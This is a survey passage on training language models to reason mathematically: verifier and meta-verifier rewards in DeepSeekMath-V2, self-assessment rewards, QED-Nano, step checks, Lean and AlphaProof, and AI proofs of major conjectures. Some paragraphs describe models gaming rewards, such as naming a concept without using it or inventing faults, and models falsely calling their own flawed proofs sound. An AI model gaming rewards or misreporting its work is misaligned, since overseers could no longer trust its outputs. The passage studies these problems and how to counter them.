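| MATH | 69.1 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| MMLU-STEM | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.7 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 34.5 |

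CORE-CR beat the verifier version on six of the seven benchmarks. CORE-Base, which had no concept signal beyond the quizzes, also matched or beat the verifier version on six. On average, the verifier lowered scores by about half a point.

One likely reason is that the verifier was the same model as the learner, so it had the same gap between stating definitions and applying them. A model that mistakes kA for an orthogonal matrix will approve a solution that uses the definition to reach the same conclusion. The learner could also have earned the bonus by naming the concept prominently without using it. Yuan and colleagues had better results with a rubric model trained on a much stronger model's marks.

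Four of the seven benchmarks are school word problems in arithmetic, where knowing the definition of an orthogonal matrix doesn't help. The published comparison leaves out the textbook exercises, where a reward for using the right concept was most likely to make a difference. The comparison shows that a weak verifier is a poor way to raise general mathematics scores, but not whether an accurate one would teach concepts better than prompting does.

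## Rewarding whole proofs

Rewarding reasoning requires a better verifier than CORE's concept verifier. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) put much of their effort in *DeepSeekMath-V2* into building one. They work at DeepSeek, which had decided ten months earlier against using process reward models for R1.

Researchers give two reasons for not relying on final-answer rewards alone. A wrong argument can end in the right answer, and many theorems have no final answer to check. For example, one theorem states that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. The conclusion is already in the statement, so only the proof can be graded. Researchers also observe that models trained on final answers judge proofs poorly, often approving ones with obvious errors.

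### Training a grader and checking its complaints

The DeepSeek team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0. On that scale, three attempts at the theorem above might score as follows:

- **0:** The attempt checks n = 1 to 10 and concludes that the pattern always holds.
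- **0.5:** It factors n³ − n into (n − 1)n(n + 1) and notes that of three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. It concludes that 6 divides the product, but doesn't mention that 2 and 3 have no common factor.
- **1:** It makes the same argument and includes the missing remark.

The team trained a verifier to read a proof without a reference solution, list its faults and give a score. The verifier's reward, as long as it kept to the required format, was

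1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. The verifier could give the second attempt the correct score of 0.5, list the false objection that three consecutive numbers might all be odd, and still earn full reward.

To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's reports, and the team used their scores to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so the verifier can lose its whole reward for inventing a fault. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the true improvement may be smaller.

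As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find. The team then sampled many reports on each proof and used meta-verification to discard the invented faults. A proof got the lowest score that enough of the remaining reports supported, or 1 if no report found a real fault. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones, and spot checks agreed well with experts. This partly answers DeepSeek's earlier objection that human labelling doesn't scale. It also means that if the verifier can't recognise some kind of error, proofs with that error get a label of 1.

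### Rewarding a prover for reporting its own faults

When the team asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The verifier scores the proof, and meta-verification scores the quality of the self-assessment. The table's assumed quality scores are 1 for an accurate self-assessment and 0 for a false claim that the proof is sound.

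| Proof | Model's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 1.00 |
| Small gaps | Small gaps | 0.62 |
| Small gaps | Sound | 0.38 |
| Fatal error | Fatal error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Sound | 0 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for hiding it, but a better proof gets a higher reward still, so the model gains nothing by writing a bad proof and admitting its faults. The reward also gives GRPO a training signal when every proof in a group fails, because accurate self-assessments still score higher than inaccurate ones. But like an answer reward, it applies one advantage to the whole response and doesn't identify the faulty step.

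For the hardest problems, the finished model started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports checking each one. It then revised the best proofs to fix the reported faults, and repeated this process up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. If each check had a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, and the checks were independent, at least one of the 64 would find it 99.9% of the time. In practice, the checks aren't independent, because the same model will miss some of the same flaws each time.

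Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal, and also reached gold level on China's 2024 olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

People graded these results, so they don't depend on the verifier's scores. But they combine the effects of the proof reward and a very long search, and Shao, Luo and colleagues didn't train the same model on final answers for comparison.

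### Proof rewards compared with answer rewards

A later paper, *ProofVerifier* (2026), describes a way to cut the annotation work for this kind of training by a factor of more than 12. The grader is trained on labels that several language models agree on, and people audit a portion of them.

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with only 4 billion parameters to write olympiad proofs. The model first learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then trained with GRPO on problems for which Gemini 3 Pro had written marking schemes, while a smaller model gave each proof 0 to 7 points.

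| Stage | IMO-ProofBench, average grade (%) | ProofBench, average grade (%) | IMO-AnswerBench, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After proof rewards | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the gain on the first test, but the proof rewards added about 12 points on the second. Rewarding proofs can also improve final answers. It added 10 points on problems that require only an answer, although the model hadn't trained on any.

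An experienced evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs. The starting model's proofs often contained circular arguments and unjustified simplifications, which the evaluator blamed on too much training for final answers. That explanation is reasonable but untested, because the team reports no run with an answer-only reward on the same problems. The evaluator found no clear evidence of reward hacking and agreed with the automatic grades on most problems.

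The trained model also tended strongly towards heavy computation in geometry, much as Solution C multiplies out the fraction instead of using the identity. Qu and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning favours this style over finding a structural insight early. A grader that accepts any valid argument does not penalise it.

*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison, using logic problems. For each step, the model had to give the facts it used, its conclusion and a rule of logic. A program tested whether the facts could all be true while the conclusion was false. In the paper's example, a model concludes that Alex has no access because Alex isn't a manager. The step fails because people who aren't managers can also have access, and Alex has it as an engineer.

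They trained Qwen3-8B with and without rewards for passing these checks. Both versions also had an answer reward, which went only to the steps the answer relied on.

| Hard problems, % | With step checks | Without step checks |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92.6 | 90.3 |
| Steps that follow from the facts cited | 93.6 | 82.5 |
| Steps that also pass the stricter rule check | 90.2 | 57.7 |

The step checks made little difference to accuracy. The largest difference is in the last row, but part of it comes from valid steps that name the wrong rule. The 11-point difference in valid steps is stronger evidence that the checks helped, though the test used the same kind of check that the first model had trained on.

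### A program that checks every inference

Most mathematics is much harder to state formally than logic puzzles are. Lean is a programming language for writing formal mathematics. A person or a model states a theorem in Lean and then writes its proof, usually as a series of commands called *tactics*, such as splitting the problem into cases or applying a known result. A core program called the kernel then checks that the proof derives the theorem from the axioms.

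The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the finished proof and 0 if it doesn't. Like an answer reward, it arrives only at the end, but Lean accepts a proof only if every inference is valid. For validity, rewarding the outcome is therefore equivalent to rewarding the process. Suppose the theorem is that the fraction from the first section equals 50/61. Lean would accept Solutions A and C but reject Solution B, which would need a false general rule for striking out exponents.

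*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained in Lean. A 3-billion-parameter network proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains, and a search program tries out the tactics. For the training set, a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations changed a problem's meaning but were still usable, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement without an answer key.

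AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for every tactic it applies until Lean accepts the proof or the computing budget runs out. No tactic earns credit for looking promising, so adding unnecessary tactics only lowers the total. If a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts toward the total. For example, if one tactic splits a goal into two parts that need three and four more tactics, the total is −1 − 4 = −5.

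At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold. Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro guessed hundreds of candidate answers, which included the right one each time. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong candidates and proved the right answer for three of the four problems. Guessing did no harm here because a correct guess earned no credit without a proof.

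Lean also reports where a failed proof first goes wrong, so it can score steps without the errors of a trained scorer. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, gave every tactic in an accepted proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error got −0.05 and the rest got −0.1. They added these scores to the whole-proof reward for a 7-billion-parameter model. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the share of problems solved within 64 attempts rose by 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for the whole-proof reward alone. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems, neither reward improved that measure. Modest gains make sense, because step scores can make learning more efficient, but the whole-proof reward already excludes invalid derivations.

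### Two valid proofs of one theorem

Lean's guarantee doesn't extend to the choice of concept. The theorem that 6 divides n³ − n has at least two quite different proofs.

One way to prove that 6 divides n³ − n is to count the ways to choose three people from a group of n + 1. There are (n + 1)n(n − 1)/6 ways, which equals (n³ − n)/6. This count must be a whole number, so n³ − n is divisible by 6.

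The other proof checks cases. Dividing n by 6 leaves a remainder r between 0 and 5, and n³ − n is divisible by 6 exactly when r³ − r is. The six values of r³ − r are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6.

Lean would accept both proofs, so a reward of 1 or 0 would be the same for each. AlphaProof's reward might even be higher for the proof by cases. Suppose one tactic creates the six cases and each case then takes one more tactic to prove. Only the longest branch counts, so the total is −2. If the counting argument takes five tactics in a row, its total is −5.

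The difference matters when the theorem changes. For example, the product of any ten consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 10!, or 3,628,800. The counting proof barely changes, as it now counts the ways to choose ten people, while checking every remainder would take more than three and a half million cases.

A developer could give an extra reward for general proofs. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) adds a bonus when one proof works for several candidate answers, such as both 3 and 6 as divisors of 12. The bonus is meant to save computation. A proof that uses a general concept can earn it, but presumably so can one that just has Lean do the arithmetic for each candidate.

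### What AI had proved by late 2026

By late 2026, AI had proved theorems far beyond competition mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company stated its results fully in Lean.

On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day because the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Checking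 the statement matters in training too, because a model can earn a reward for proving a theorem that was mistranslated into Lean.

Three days later, Anthropic posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. The result implies that some polynomials cannot be computed efficiently using only additions and multiplications. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean. OpenAI posted its own proof, also with a formal version, about four hours later. The journalist 张 (2026) writes in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key points.

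These accounts describe the proofs and how people checked them, but not how the companies rewarded the models in training. A proof in Lean doesn't settle that question, since a model can use Lean as a tool while solving a problem, whatever reward it was trained on. The results show that AI can produce valid new mathematics, but not whether that ability came from answer rewards, graded proofs, formal checking or some mixture.

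The Riemann proof also shows that a proof can be verified well before it is explained. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed every check, including one by a second, independently written kernel. Rubinstein also began a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, but it does not yet prove any of them outright.
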